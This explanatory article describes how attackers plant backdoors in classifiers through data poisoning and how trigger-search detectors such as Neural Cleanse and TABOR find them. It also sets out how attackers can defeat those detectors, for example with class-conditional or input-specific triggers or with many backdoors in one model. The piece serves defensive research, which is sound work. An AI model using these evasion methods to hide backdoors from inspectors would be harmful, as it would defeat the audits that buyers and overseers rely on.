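# Finding Backdoors in Classifiers by Searching for the Smallest Input Change That Flips the Prediction

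## What a backdoor is and why it leaves a shortcut

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has hidden in a trained neural network and that appears only when an input contains a particular mark, called the trigger. For example, a face-recognition model with a backdoor may normally identify people correctly but identify anyone with a certain symbol on or near their face as Bill Gates. Some papers call a backdoor a "Trojan".

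Trigger search is a way to inspect a finished model for such behaviour without knowing what the trigger looks like. For each class, the inspector computes the smallest change that would make the model assign inputs from every other class to it, and suspects a class that needs an unusually small change. The method dates from 2019, when Wang, Yao and colleagues published *Neural Cleanse*. The US standards institute NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, credits them with the first reconstruction of triggers. Many later detectors compute something different but follow the same procedure, which Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025) describe in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*. They solve one optimisation problem per class, obtain one number from each, and raise an alarm when one of the numbers is a clear outlier.

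### How an attacker plants a backdoor

A classifier takes an input, which in most of this literature is an image, and returns a probability for each class. Its prediction is the class with the highest probability. The classifier computes these probabilities through layers of simple arithmetic whose behaviour depends on a large number of weights, often millions. During training, an algorithm works through images that already have class labels and adjusts the weights until the predictions match the labels as closely as possible. This procedure doesn't check whether the labels are right or whether the model has picked up the feature its makers had in mind.

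*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) showed how to exploit this. The attacker chooses a small pattern and a target class for the model to output whenever the pattern is present. The attacker then stamps the pattern on some of the training images, changes their labels to the target class, and trains the model on both the clean and the stamped images. The model learns its ordinary task from the clean images. The stamped images may show anything, but they all contain the pattern, so the easy way for the model to fit their labels is to predict the target class whenever it detects the pattern.

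The user normally fixes the model's design, so an attacker can't add a second network that detects the trigger and overrules the first. The weights of a single network have to handle both normal classification and the trigger. Gu and colleagues found that they can. In their digit classifiers, some first-layer filters responded specifically to the trigger, and in their traffic-sign classifiers, groups of neurons in a late layer were active only when the trigger was present.

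Gu and colleagues' digit experiment used about the smallest trigger possible, a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, where the normal images are always dark. They ran the attack for all 90 pairs of a source class (the true digit) and a target class (the digit the attacker wants). The error on clean images was never more than 0.17 percentage points above that of an honestly trained model, and at most 0.09% of the stamped images were not classified as the target digit. For traffic signs, they trained a model to classify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign when it had a yellow square the size of a Post-it note on it. The model did so for about 90% of the stamped stop signs in the test data. They then stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the model classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

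The classic way to insert a backdoor is to poison the training data. An attacker can also alter a model after training, as in two of the face-recognition models that Wang and colleagues examined. Trigger search analyzes only the final weights, so it applies in both cases.

### Why an accuracy test does not show it

Two numbers describe a backdoored model. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that it classifies correctly. The attack success rate is the share of inputs carrying the trigger that it assigns to the target class. *From Internal Diagnosis to External Auditing* (2026) defines the attack success rate only over inputs whose true class is not already the target, which is sensible, since a picture from the target class would otherwise count as a success even if the trigger did nothing. If x′ is the input x with the trigger added, y the true class of x, t the target class and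 f the model's prediction, then

attack success rate = P( f(x′) = t, given that y ≠ t ).

A buyer who tests a model on held-out images measures only clean accuracy, because the test images carry no trigger. Four models that Wang and colleagues backdoored with the BadNets method show how little this reveals. The trigger was a white square in the bottom right corner that covered roughly 1% of the image, and they stamped it on 10% to 20% of the training data.

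| Task | Classes | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy with backdoor | Clean accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 99.90% | 98.54% | 98.88% |
| German traffic signs | 43 | 97.40% | 96.51% | 96.83% |
| Faces (PubFig) | 65 | 97.03% | 95.69% | 98.31% |
| Faces (YouTube Face) | 1,283 | 97.20% | 97.50% | 98.14% |

Someone who could compare the backdoored model with a clean version of the same model might notice the largest drop in accuracy, 2.62 percentage points on PubFig. A buyer has no clean version, so a model that is a point or two less accurate than it could have been looks like the result of a mediocre training run.

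Trying out triggers by hand is also hopeless. Even if the buyer knew that the trigger was a 4-by-4 square of pixels, each black or white, in a 32-by-32 image, there would be 65,536 possible patterns and 841 positions, or about 55 million candidates. A real trigger can have any shape and any colours.

### The shortcut

Wang and colleagues therefore consider how far an input must move to change its predicted class. All possible images can be thought of as points in a space, which the classifier divides into one region per class. Their illustration reduces this space to a line on which three regions, A, B and C, lie side by side. In a model without a backdoor, a change that gets every B and C classified as A must move even the farthest C across all of region B and into A. This change is large because it has to make up for everything that distinguishes a C from an A.

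Now suppose the model has a backdoor with target class A. In the illustration, training has added a second axis, perpendicular to the line, that measures how much of the trigger an image contains. Clean images are near zero on this axis. Class A now also includes a new region a short way along it, right beside regions B and C. This region creates a shortcut, because an image anywhere in B or C can reach it by the same short step, however far along the line the image is from the original region A.

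In symbols, let δ(i → t) be the size of the smallest change that turns all inputs of class i into class t, and let |T| be the size of a trigger T whose target class is t. The first observation in *Neural Cleanse* is

δ(i → t) ≤ |T|.

The proof is one line. The trigger is itself a change that does the job, and the smallest such change cannot be larger than the trigger. Since the trigger works whatever class the input comes from, the same bound holds for the change that carries inputs of all classes into t, written δ(all → t). The second observation adds a comparison with the other classes:

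δ(all → t) ≤ |T| ≪ min over i ≠ t of δ(all → i).

The rightmost term is the value of δ for the easiest class to reach other than the target, and ≪ means "much smaller than". An inspector knows neither t nor |T|, but can estimate δ(all → i) for every class i and check whether one value is far below the rest.

The left-hand inequality in that line follows from the definitions, at least for a trigger that always works. A trigger that succeeds on 97% of inputs bounds the change only for those inputs. The ≪ is unproven. It relies on the assumptions that an attacker will keep the trigger small to escape notice and that no honest class happens to be easy to reach from all the others. Wang and colleagues argue for it by intuition and then test it.

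The size of the trigger is only an upper bound on the smallest change that flips the prediction. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) show in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* that patterns quite unlike the planted trigger can activate the same backdoor, so the smallest change may be smaller than the trigger and look nothing like it.

### Backdoor triggers and adversarial examples

One objection is that models without a backdoor also have adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly, often invisibly, so that the model misclassifies them. Why, then, isn't a small change enough to reach every class?

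Wang and colleagues distinguish a backdoor trigger, which works on arbitrary images, from an adversarial change, which is made for one image, is ineffective on others, and requires no tampering with the model. Gu and colleagues similarly describe adversarial examples as bugs in models that nobody sabotaged. Because an adversarial change can be made for a single image, δ(all → t) is defined above as the size of one change that must work on all the inputs at once. If the inspector computed a separate change for each image, every class of every model would look close.

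Some adversarial changes, though, work on many images. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, computed a single faint pattern for each of six untampered networks that changed the prediction on 78% to 94% of new photographs. These patterns are less of a threat to trigger search than they seem, partly because they only had to produce some wrong label, not a chosen one, although in the network examined most images did end up in a few dominant classes. They are also small only in the sense that they change each pixel's value by at most 10 on a scale of about 250. *Neural Cleanse* measures size by how much of the image the change overwrites, counting a partly overwritten pixel as a fraction. By that measure, a shift of 10 in every pixel of a 224 by 224 image comes to at least roughly 2,000 pixels, compared with 576 for the white square in the PubFig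 model.

*Adversarial Patch* (2017) describes patches that anyone can print and place in any scene to make an untampered classifier report a chosen class. With one such sticker on a table, the model classified the image as a toaster with 99% confidence. These patches have all the properties that the search looks for in a trigger, because they are compact, work across images and target one class.

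The remaining differences between a backdoor trigger and an adversarial patch are where the pattern comes from and, one hopes, how large it has to be. The maker of an adversarial patch has to find a pattern to which the model already responds. A backdoor attacker can pick a yellow square or a single pixel and train the model to respond to it, so a trigger can be much smaller than any pattern that would fool a clean model. But this is a difference of degree. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on backdoor detection, that a patch that causes strong misclassification could be either. The programme's test team trained its models to resist adversarial examples as far as was reasonable to keep the two apart, but someone inspecting a stranger's model can't assume it was trained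 that way.

### What the argument assumes

The inequalities hold, and single out one class, only under four conditions.

- The trigger is one fixed change, the same for every input. NIST notes that methods of this kind generally assume a fixed pattern. If the pixels to be changed differ from image to image, there need be no single small change for the search to find.
- The trigger is small by the measure that the inspector uses. A large one still bounds δ(all → t), but the bound is then too loose to set the target class apart.
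- It works on inputs of every class. Reese and colleagues call such triggers global, as opposed to class-conditional triggers, which act only on images from a chosen source class. With a class-conditional trigger δ(i → t) is small for that source class i, while δ(all → t) may be as large as for any honest class.
- Most classes are not targets. A value can be unusually low only against a majority of ordinary ones. Wang and colleagues justify this by the attacker's wish for stealth, since each further backdoor in the same model adds to the risk of discovery.

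None of these is a law of nature, and an attacker who has read *Neural Cleanse* can set out to violate any of them.

### What the inspector has to work with

Wang and colleagues assume the inspector has the trained model, a set of clean, correctly labelled inputs, and enough computing power to run and test the model. Six years later, Yang and colleagues assume much the same, with the inspector independently gathering a small set of clean examples from all classes. The inspector cannot see the training data. Yang and colleagues give the example of a government agency that buys a model and has no right to see its training data. Reese and colleagues give the same reason for TrojAI's focus, noting that many organisations get their models from vendors or public repositories.

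The inspector can estimate δ(all → i) by changing clean images of other classes to push them towards class i and computing the model's response. This requires neither the training data, which the inspector would need to look for stamped images, nor the trigger, which they would need to measure an attack success rate.

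## Running the search for one class

For a given class t, the inspector wants to find δ(all → t), the size of the smallest single change that makes the network classify images of all other classes as t. Nobody can compute this exactly for a network of realistic size, but gradient descent, which trains networks by adjusting their weights a little at a time, gives a usable approximation. The trigger search keeps the weights fixed and uses gradient descent to adjust an overlay on the images instead.

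### The objective

Wang and colleagues describe the overlay with two arrays. The pattern Δ holds a colour for every pixel. The mask m holds one number between 0 and 1 for every pixel, which determines how much of that colour goes onto the image. Applying the overlay to an image x gives

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ,

with the multiplication done pixel by pixel. Where m is 1, the pattern's colour replaces the original, and where m is 0 the pixel stays as it was. A value of 0.3 gives a blend of 30% pattern and 70% original. Every image gets the same m and the same Δ.

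The search minimises, over m and Δ,

ℓ(t, f(x′)) + λ · Σ m,

averaged over a set of clean images. Here f(x′) stands for all the class probabilities that the model computes for x′, and ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability of class t. It is close to 0 when the model is sure of t and about 4.6 when the model gives t a probability of 1%. The second term is the trigger size, the sum of the mask's values, multiplied by a weight λ.

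The triggers that attackers stamp on images usually have a mask of zeros and ones, but the search allows values in between because gradient descent needs them. A gradient measures how the objective responds to a very small change in a value, and a value that has to be 0 or 1 can't change by a small amount. With a continuous mask, one backward pass through the network shows whether slightly more or less overlay at each pixel would improve the objective.

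λ sets how much misclassification the search will give up for a smaller trigger. If λ is tiny, the overlay flips nearly every image but may cover half of it. If λ is huge, the lowest value of the objective belongs to an empty mask, which flips nothing. No single value suits every model and class, so Wang and colleagues adjust λ during the search to keep more than 99% of the images in class t.

### The procedure

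The details of the search are in *visualizer.py*, the program Wang (2018) published alongside the paper to run it. With its default settings, the program works as follows.

1. Choose a class t, fill the mask and pattern with starting values, and set λ to 0.
2. Take a batch of 32 clean images, apply the overlay to each, run the model and compute the objective.
3. Compute the gradient of the objective with respect to m and Δ, and change both slightly in the direction that lowers it.
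4. After a fixed number of batches, which make up one round, compute the share of images that the model assigned to t. If the share is at least 99% and the mask is the smallest so far to achieve this, save the mask and pattern.
5. Adjust λ. As long as it is 0, wait for ten successful rounds in a row and then give it a small positive value. After that, multiply it by 1.5 whenever ten rounds in a row succeed, and divide it by about 1.84 whenever ten in a row fail.
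6. Go back to step 2, until the size stops improving or the rounds run out.
7. Return the saved mask and pattern. The sum of the mask is the estimate of δ(all → t).

The search first finds an overlay of any size that works, then shrinks it until it nearly stops working. The weight on the size penalty, λ, drops faster than it rises, so the search recovers quickly when it has shrunk the overlay too much.

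Step 3 uses the Adam optimiser. Plain gradient descent moves every value by its gradient times one fixed step length. This works badly when some values have gradients thousands of times larger than others, because a step length small enough for the large gradients barely moves the values with small ones. Adam keeps two running averages for each value, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares, and divides the first by the square root of the second. The first average smooths out noise between batches, and the division gives every value a step of similar length.

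A gradient step could also push a mask value below 0 or above 1. Wang's code prevents this by storing an unrestricted number u for each pixel and computing m = ½ tanh(u) + ½, which always lies between 0 and 1. It treats the colours the same way.

### A toy example

A classifier computes a score for each class before it computes probabilities, and it predicts the class with the highest score. Take an image of 100 pixels, and suppose the score of class t is 5.9 points below that of the true class. Overwriting an ordinary pixel with the best colour closes 0.2 points of this gap, so flipping the prediction takes 30 pixels without a backdoor. Now suppose an attacker has planted a backdoor with a four-pixel trigger in one corner, and overwriting each of these pixels closes 2 points. Flipping the prediction then takes only three pixels.

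How does the search end up in the corner? If only the two classes compete, the gradient has a simple form. Let p be the current probability of class t. A mask value grows if

(points the pixel closes) × (1 − p) > λ

and shrinks if the left side is smaller than λ. The left side is ten times as large for a corner pixel as for an ordinary one, at every stage of the search. As λ rises, the ordinary pixels therefore lose out long before the corner pixels do. The table gives the overlay at which the search comes to rest for several values of λ.

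| λ | Mask total in the corner | Mask total elsewhere | Trigger size | Prediction flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 96 | 100 | yes |
| 0.001 | 4 | 16 | 20 | yes |
| 0.01 | 4 | 4.2 | 8.2 | yes |
| 0.1 | 4 | 0 | 4 | yes |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 3.5 | yes |
| 0.9 | 3.05 | 0 | 3.05 | yes |
| 1.2 | 2.7 | 0 | 2.7 | no |

With no penalty, every pixel helps a little and the mask fills the whole image. At λ = 0.1, only the corner is left. Above λ = 1, the prediction no longer flips, so the schedule lowers λ again, and the mask's size stays around 2.95. This is less than the planted trigger's size of 4 because one of the four pixels is nearly redundant. Likewise, in a real model, Wang and colleagues' digit classifier, the search recovered a mask of size 12 for a 4-by-4 white square, whose full size is 16.

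The example also shows why λ can't be the same for all classes. In a class without a backdoor, where every pixel closes 0.2 points, λ = 0.5 exceeds the left side of the inequality from the start, so the mask shrinks to nothing and the search finds no trigger, although one of size 29.5 exists. The schedule lets λ settle near 0.1 for this class and near 1 for the backdoored one.

The search is harder in real networks because the effect of one pixel depends on the others. If a backdoor responds only to the complete square, changing a single corner pixel may barely move the prediction toward the target class, and the gradient provides little evidence that the corner matters.

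### Clean images and starting values

Wang and colleagues mostly ran the search on the full training set, which an inspector normally doesn't have, so they repeated it with half of the test images. For PubFig, that was 325 photographs, or about five per person. The comparison across classes still separated all six backdoored models from their clean counterparts. Later work uses fewer images. Tao, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning*, used 100 images for datasets of small pictures and 50 for the large photographs in ImageNet. Cheng, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *BEAGLE*, assume about 100 per model.

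With so few images, the overlay may overfit to them. Tao and colleagues required 90% success on their 100 images, but the Neural Cleanse triggers flipped only 66% of unseen images on average. These searches used a clean model and went from one source class to one other class, so a planted trigger may generalize better. Still, the gap is large enough that an inspector should measure the success rate on held-out clean images, as Wang and colleagues did with the other half of their test data.

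The search also needs starting values for the mask and pattern, which are usually random. These values matter because the objective is not convex, so gradient descent can stop at a local minimum that is not the lowest one. Neither *Neural Cleanse* nor any of its successors guarantees that this won't happen. Cheng and colleagues point out that a backdoor may occupy a small, isolated region of input space, which a gradient search starting from clean images can easily miss. *Eliminating Backdoors in Neural Code Models for Secure Code Understanding* (2024) describes the same problem for models that read program code. When the random starting trigger is at certain positions in the code, the search tends to end at a change that flips the prediction but is unrelated to the backdoor. The paper's remedy is to identify those positions first and start elsewhere.

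For images, a simple precaution is to run the search from several starting points and keep the smallest successful result. This is sound because no overlay that works on all the images can be smaller than the true minimum, so a search that gets stuck can overestimate δ(all → t) but never underestimate it. If t is the backdoor's target class, however, an overestimate can hide the backdoor.

### When to stop

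Wang's code stops early only if three conditions hold: it has found a working trigger, λ has gone both up and down at least once, and the best trigger size has shrunk by less than 1% per round for 20 rounds in a row. The condition on λ matters most, because until λ has been high enough to make the attack fail, you can't tell how much smaller the trigger could get.

*Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (2021) shows how stopping the search too early can miss a backdoor. It tracks the trigger sizes of all classes over many rounds for two backdoored models from TrojAI, the US detection programme. In one model, the target class had the smallest trigger after the first round. In the other, the target class had a very large trigger at that point and stood out only after much more optimisation. Classes without a backdoor can instead have a small trigger early on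 that then hardly shrinks.

The success threshold is also a choice. Requiring more than 99% success is strict, because most of the BadNets triggers that Wang and colleagues planted don't reach it. In those cases, the recovered trigger has to work better than the planted one and may have to be larger. Wang and colleagues report that their detection results hardly depended on the threshold. With a lower threshold, such as the 90% used by Tao and colleagues, a few odd images can't inflate the trigger.

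### What goes wrong with the plain size penalty

Ideally, the search would penalise the number of pixels that the overlay changes, but a count has no useful gradient, so *Neural Cleanse* penalises the sum of the mask's values instead. Unlike a penalty on squared values, this pushes a mask value down just as hard at 0.01 as at 0.9, so it can drive the value to zero. However, the sum does not depend on where the pixels are or how the total is spread over them. Five hundred pixels at 0.05 give the same penalty as 25 pixels at 1.

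Guo, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *TABOR*, trained one clean and one backdoored traffic-sign classifier and sorted the wrong or inaccurate triggers that a search returned into four groups. Some were far too large and usually didn't overlap the planted trigger. Others consisted of pixels scattered over the whole image. A third group looked like plausible stickers but covered the traffic sign itself, which changes the prediction because the sign is no longer visible. The fourth group was in the right place but covered the planted trigger plus unnecessary pixels around it.

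For this experiment, Guo and colleagues give an objective that contains only the classification loss and no size penalty, so the oversized results are unsurprising. But they found similar faults when they ran *Neural Cleanse* itself. TABOR adds four penalties to the loss to address these faults.

- Against large triggers, it penalises both the values and the squared values of the mask, and does the same for any colour in the pattern outside the mask.
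- Against scattered triggers, it penalises the squared difference between neighbouring mask values. A compact block has such differences only along its edge, while isolated pixels have them on every side.
- Against triggers that cover the object, it blanks out the masked area and adds the loss for the image's true class. This loss stays low only if the model can still recognise what is left.
- Against surplus pixels, it puts the trigger on an otherwise empty image and adds the loss for class t. A trigger that really controls the prediction should do so without any help from the picture behind it.

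These penalties have six weights in total. TABOR starts all six at small values, raises them together when enough images flip, and lowers them together when too few do. This extends the λ schedule to several terms.

Guo and colleagues compared the recovered masks with the planted ones in 20 traffic-sign models whose triggers differed in shape, size and position. On average, 60% of the area *Neural Cleanse* recovered lay inside the planted trigger, and the recovered area covered 43% of that trigger. For TABOR the averages were 92% and 52%. So the extra penalties are good at removing pixels outside the trigger, but they recover only a little more of the trigger itself. Some of the missing pixels may be unnecessary for flipping the prediction, like the fourth corner pixel in the toy example. On ImageNet models, *Neural Cleanse* never recovered more than 14% of the planted area, while TABOR recovered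 between 1% and 93%.

TABOR relies on assumptions about the attacker. Guo and colleagues consider only triggers that are simple shapes or symbols in the corners of images, and the penalty on covering the object makes sense only for those. If the trigger were a pair of glasses in the middle of a face, the search would penalize the correct answer. In backdoored models, TABOR also tended to report additional classes that nobody had targeted. Guo and colleagues regard this as harmless because TABOR still correctly identified the models as backdoored.

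### Searching without a mask

Tao and colleagues attribute the problem to the product m · Δ. When a pixel's mask value is near zero, its colour has almost no effect on the loss, so the search gets little information about which colour would work. And while the colour is wrong, raising the mask value doesn't help either. Because each has to be right before the other can improve, there are many local minima where the search can get stuck.

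The search typically produces a trigger with many faint pixels. Tao and colleagues ran the *Neural Cleanse* search ten times on a clean model for 32-by-32 CIFAR-10 pictures, looking for a trigger that would make the model classify aeroplanes as dogs. A large share of the mask values lay between 0 and 0.1. One such trigger changed 725 of the 1,024 pixels and flipped the prediction for 66% of the aeroplanes. Simply deleting the faint pixels didn't work, because the success rate fell quickly once fewer than about 150 remained.

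Their alternative has no mask. It adds a change directly to each colour value of each pixel:

x′ = clip( x + 255 · ½(tanh(b⁺) + 1) − 255 · ½(tanh(b⁻) + 1) ).

Here b⁺ and b⁻ are unrestricted numbers that control how much the value goes up and down, and "clip" keeps the result between 0 and 255. The penalty sums similar tanh terms over all pixels, counting only the colour channel with the largest change in each pixel.

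This works because tanh is steep in the middle and flat at both ends, so values that gradient descent moves tend to end up at one of the flat ends. In ½(tanh(b) + 1), the flat ends correspond to zero change and the largest possible change. A single tanh for both directions would put zero change in the steep middle, between the largest increase and the largest decrease, where hardly any pixel would stay. With two functions, zero change is at a flat end of both, so most pixels can settle there.

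To change the prediction from aeroplane to dog, this search found a trigger of 39 pixels that worked on 83% of the images. Over all pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, its triggers flipped 78% of unseen images on average. *Neural Cleanse* triggers flipped 66%, but only 40% when Tao and colleagues cut them down to the same number of pixels. The difference was larger on ImageNet, where the *Neural Cleanse* triggers changed about half of the 50,000 pixels and flipped 42% of the images. The new search's triggers changed between 432 and 822 pixels, flipped 62%, and took less than half the time to compute.

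The comparison is slightly unfair to *Neural Cleanse*, which minimises the sum of the mask rather than the number of pixels it touches. More importantly, these figures come from clean models, so they show that the new search also finds much smaller triggers for classes without a backdoor. Detection depends on the difference in trigger size between the target class and the rest, which may be why it improved less. On 300 TrojAI models, the new search improved the K-Arm detector's accuracy by 2%, from close to 90%.

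### Fixing the size instead of the success rate

Everything so far fixes the success rate and measures the size that it takes. An inspector can also do the reverse, by allowing a change of at most some size B, searching for the overlay that flips the most images within this limit, and recording the share that flips:

maximise the share of images with f(x′) = t, subject to size ≤ B.

In the toy example, a limit of B = 3 pixels lets the search close 6 points in the backdoored class, which is enough to flip the prediction, but only 0.6 points in an honest class, which is far too little. With a limit of 2 pixels neither class flips, and with a limit of 30 both do. The method works only if B lies between the size of the trigger and the size of the change that honest classes need, and the inspector doesn't know either number in advance.

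The kind of limit matters as well. Tao and colleagues tried a search that may change every pixel, but each by at most 8 out of 255. On their ImageNet examples, it flipped the prediction for at most 14% of the images and often for none. A search with this limit would miss a small bright sticker, because the limit rules out the strong local change that the sticker makes.

Fixing the size is better when there is outside information about the trigger. Cheng and colleagues note that the TrojAI organisers announced the range of trigger sizes, the types and the possible positions before each round, which is enough to set B. Nobody announces these things before a real attack, so it is safer then to fix the success rate and let the search find the size. Fixing the size also helps when a class never reaches 99% at any reasonable size, because the share of inputs that flip is still meaningful even though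 the size of a failed trigger isn't. That share also has a natural scale from 0 to 1, which helps when a model has too few classes for one size to stand out.

Many detectors combine the two approaches. ABS first looks for neurons that a backdoor may have taken over, while FeatureRE searches in feature space. *BAN* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that both detectors usually evaluate a model by the success rate of the trigger they recover.

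### How a failed search shows itself

The clearest sign of failure is a success rate that never reaches the threshold. If no round reaches 99%, Wang's code returns the mask from the last round without warning. By default, λ is still 0 at that point, so no penalty has been applied to the mask and its size is meaningless. An inspector who reads only the sizes would still compare it with the sizes for other classes, so the success rate should always be reported with the size. In one such failure, reported by Cheng and colleagues, a version of ABS built to find colour filters returned a trigger that worked on only 20% of the images.

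A search can also reach its threshold and still fail. On the same model, whose backdoor activates when the image is slightly warped, *Neural Cleanse* returned a trigger, but it was so large that it could have been an ordinary feature of the target class. Cheng and colleagues compare this to pasting a cat onto a picture, which makes most models classify the picture as a cat, whether or not they have a backdoor.

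The inspector can't tell from a large trigger alone whether the class is really hard to reach or the search got stuck. Repeating the search from different starting points helps somewhat. If the trigger sizes vary widely, at least some runs got stuck in a poor local minimum, and even the smallest trigger found may be larger than necessary. If all runs give similarly large triggers, that is better evidence that the class is hard to reach, but they may all have missed the same small, isolated region containing a smaller trigger.

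## Deciding whether one class stands out

The search gives one trigger size for each class, but no single cutoff for a suspiciously small size works for every model. Wang and colleagues recovered a trigger of size 12 for the target class in their digit model and one of size 171 in their PubFig model, whose images have 64 times as many pixels. They therefore compare each class's trigger size with those of the other classes in the same model.

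### The anomaly index

The comparison uses the median absolute deviation (MAD), a measure of spread that a few extreme values barely affect. The inspector finds the median M of all the trigger sizes, works out how far each size is from M, and takes the median of those distances. For a class with trigger size s,

anomaly index = |s − M| / (1.4826 · MAD).

The factor 1.4826 converts the MAD into a standard deviation. In a normal distribution, half of all values lie within 0.6745 standard deviations of the median, so the MAD equals 0.6745 standard deviations, and 1/0.6745 is 1.4826. If the sizes are roughly normal, the index is the number of standard deviations between a class's size and the median.

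Wang and colleagues flag a class if its index is above 2 and its trigger is smaller than the median. They ignore unusually large triggers because these only mean that a class is hard to reach. A model's index is the index of its smallest trigger.

Wang's code comes with a backdoored traffic-sign model as an example. Across its 43 classes, the median trigger size is 64.47, and the MAD multiplied by 1.4826 is 13.24. Class 33 has a trigger of size 16.12, so its index is

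(64.47 − 16.12) / 13.24 = 3.65.

The test flags a class in this model if its trigger is smaller than 64.47 − 2 × 13.24, or about 38. Only class 33 has a trigger that small.

The mean and standard deviation would work badly here, because an outlier pulls the mean towards itself and inflates the standard deviation. In a ten-class model, no value can lie more than 2.85 standard deviations from the mean, however extreme it is. The median and the MAD change little when a single class changes.

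The anomaly index has a ceiling because a trigger can't be smaller than zero. In the traffic-sign example, a trigger of size zero would score the median divided by the scaled MAD, or 64.47 / 13.24 = 4.87. If trigger sizes vary so much across the clean classes that the scaled MAD is more than half the median, the ceiling drops below 2 and the test can't flag any class.

### The 2019 results

Wang and colleagues ran the test on six backdoored models. Four were their own BadNets models, and the other two, Trojan Square and Trojan Watermark, were face-recognition models with 2,622 classes that other researchers had backdoored. All six had an index above 3, while their clean counterparts were all below 2. In each backdoored model, the target class had the smallest trigger by a wide margin.

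The test separated the backdoored models from the clean ones without error, but it also flagged some clean classes. In the YouTube Face model, which has 1,283 classes, it flagged the target class and 23 clean ones. In Trojan Square, it flagged one clean class. Wang and colleagues don't consider this a problem in practice, because these classes are easier to reach than the rest and a user may want to know about them. An inspector who only wants the most likely target can take the class with the smallest trigger.

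### What a threshold of 2 means

In a normal distribution, about 95% of ordinary values lie within two standard deviations of the centre. This does not mean, as Wang and colleagues claim, that a class with an index above 2 is more than 95% likely to be an outlier. The chance that a value outside this range belongs to a backdoor also depends on how many clean classes there are and how common backdoors are.

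A short calculation, which is not in *Neural Cleanse*, shows how much the number of classes matters. Suppose the trigger sizes of honest classes are independent and normally distributed. Then 2.3% of them fall more than two standard deviations below the median. With 1,283 classes, that makes about 29 false flags, so the 23 in the YouTube Face model are no surprise. A clean model with 43 classes would have at least one false flag with a probability of

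1 − 0.977⁴³ ≈ 63%.

Real trigger sizes don't follow these assumptions closely. If they did, a clean YouTube Face model would almost certainly have a class with an index above 2, but the one Wang and colleagues tested had none. They note that the distribution is asymmetric because sizes can't be negative, and they rely on later statistical work that applies the MAD to such distributions.

However, in *MM-BD*, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022) later found many false alarms when they ran Neural Cleanse on clean models for four image datasets. (The Wang here is Hang Wang, not Bolun Wang, the first author of *Neural Cleanse*.) The table compares their results with the calculation above.

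| Dataset | Classes | Clean models | False alarms calculated | False alarms observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 30 | 21% | 43% |
| GTSRB traffic signs | 43 | 30 | 63% | 33% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 30 | 90% | 47% |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 10 | 99% | 70% |

The calculation poorly predicts the false-alarm rate for any one dataset, but it correctly predicts that false alarms are common. Two choices in the experiments could have skewed the observed rates in opposite directions. Hang Wang and colleagues adjusted the threshold to favour the methods they compared with their own, but they also gave Neural Cleanse very few clean images (ten per class for CIFAR-10 and one per class for the other datasets).

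In *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set*, Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2019) used 100 images per class and saw false alarms in 4% to 28% of 25 clean CIFAR-10 models, depending on the search settings. The setting with the lowest rate required the overlay to flip only half of the images, but it missed 12% of the backdoors in one group of models where the other settings missed none. Some of these errors come from natural triggers, which are small changes that flip a model's predictions although nobody planted them.

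Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms but could let a backdoored model pass. Under the same assumptions of independence and normality, keeping false alarms to 5% of clean models requires a threshold of about 2.6 for ten classes, 3.0 for 43 and 3.94 for 1,283. The traffic-sign model, with an index of 3.65, would still raise an alarm, but the backdoored YouTube Face model, which scored 3.91, would fall just below its threshold.

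### Models with few classes

With two classes, the anomaly index is useless. Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, who also report weaker results on very deep networks, prove that it always has the same value. Let the two trigger sizes be a and b, with a smaller than b. The median is the midpoint, (a + b)/2, and both sizes are (b − a)/2 away from it. The MAD is then also (b − a)/2, so the index is

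((b − a)/2) / (1.4826 · (b − a)/2) = 1/1.4826 ≈ 0.67.

When a model has only two classes, the trigger sizes cancel out of the score. A model with triggers of size 1 and 1,000 scores 0.67, and so does one with triggers of size 60 and 61. Neural Cleanse therefore never flags a two-class model, so it can't find backdoors in models for tasks such as deciding whether a scan shows a disease.

With three classes the index does vary, but it is unreliable. If a clean model has trigger sizes of 58, 60 and 60.5, the median is 60, the distances from it are 2, 0 and 0.5, and the median distance is 0.5. The smallest trigger scores 2 / (1.4826 × 0.5) = 2.7, so a difference of about 3% causes a false alarm. If the sizes are instead 10, 60 and 110, the distances are 50, 0 and 50. The smallest trigger then scores only 0.67, and the test misses it even though it is one-sixth the size of the next.

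The MAD of three values is the smaller of the two gaps between neighbours. The test raises an alarm when the gap below the median is more than about three times the gap above it, even if both gaps are small. If the three sizes for a clean model were random draws from a uniform range, the test would raise a false alarm one time in four.

### Several backdoors in one model

The MAD is robust to a few extreme values but not to many. Suppose the classes without backdoors in a 43-class model have sizes like those in the traffic-sign example, and an attacker plants separate backdoors for 13 other classes, each with a recovered trigger of size 16. The median falls from 64 to about 57, and the scaled MAD rises from 13 to about 24. Each target class then has an index of only about 1.7, so having so many backdoors keeps any one of them from standing out.

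Wang and colleagues tested models with several target classes, using differently coloured triggers. In their traffic-sign model, detection became unreliable once more than 8 of the 43 classes were targets. The test worked with up to 3 of 10 classes as targets in the digit model, 24 of 65 in PubFig and 375 of 1,283 in YouTube Face.

Neural Cleanse argued that an attacker would avoid planting many backdoors for fear of discovery. But when detection depends on one class standing out, extra backdoors make discovery less likely. The digit, traffic-sign and PubFig models could also learn a separate trigger for every class without losing accuracy on clean images. The average attack success rate dropped noticeably only in YouTube Face, once more than about 16% of the classes were targets.

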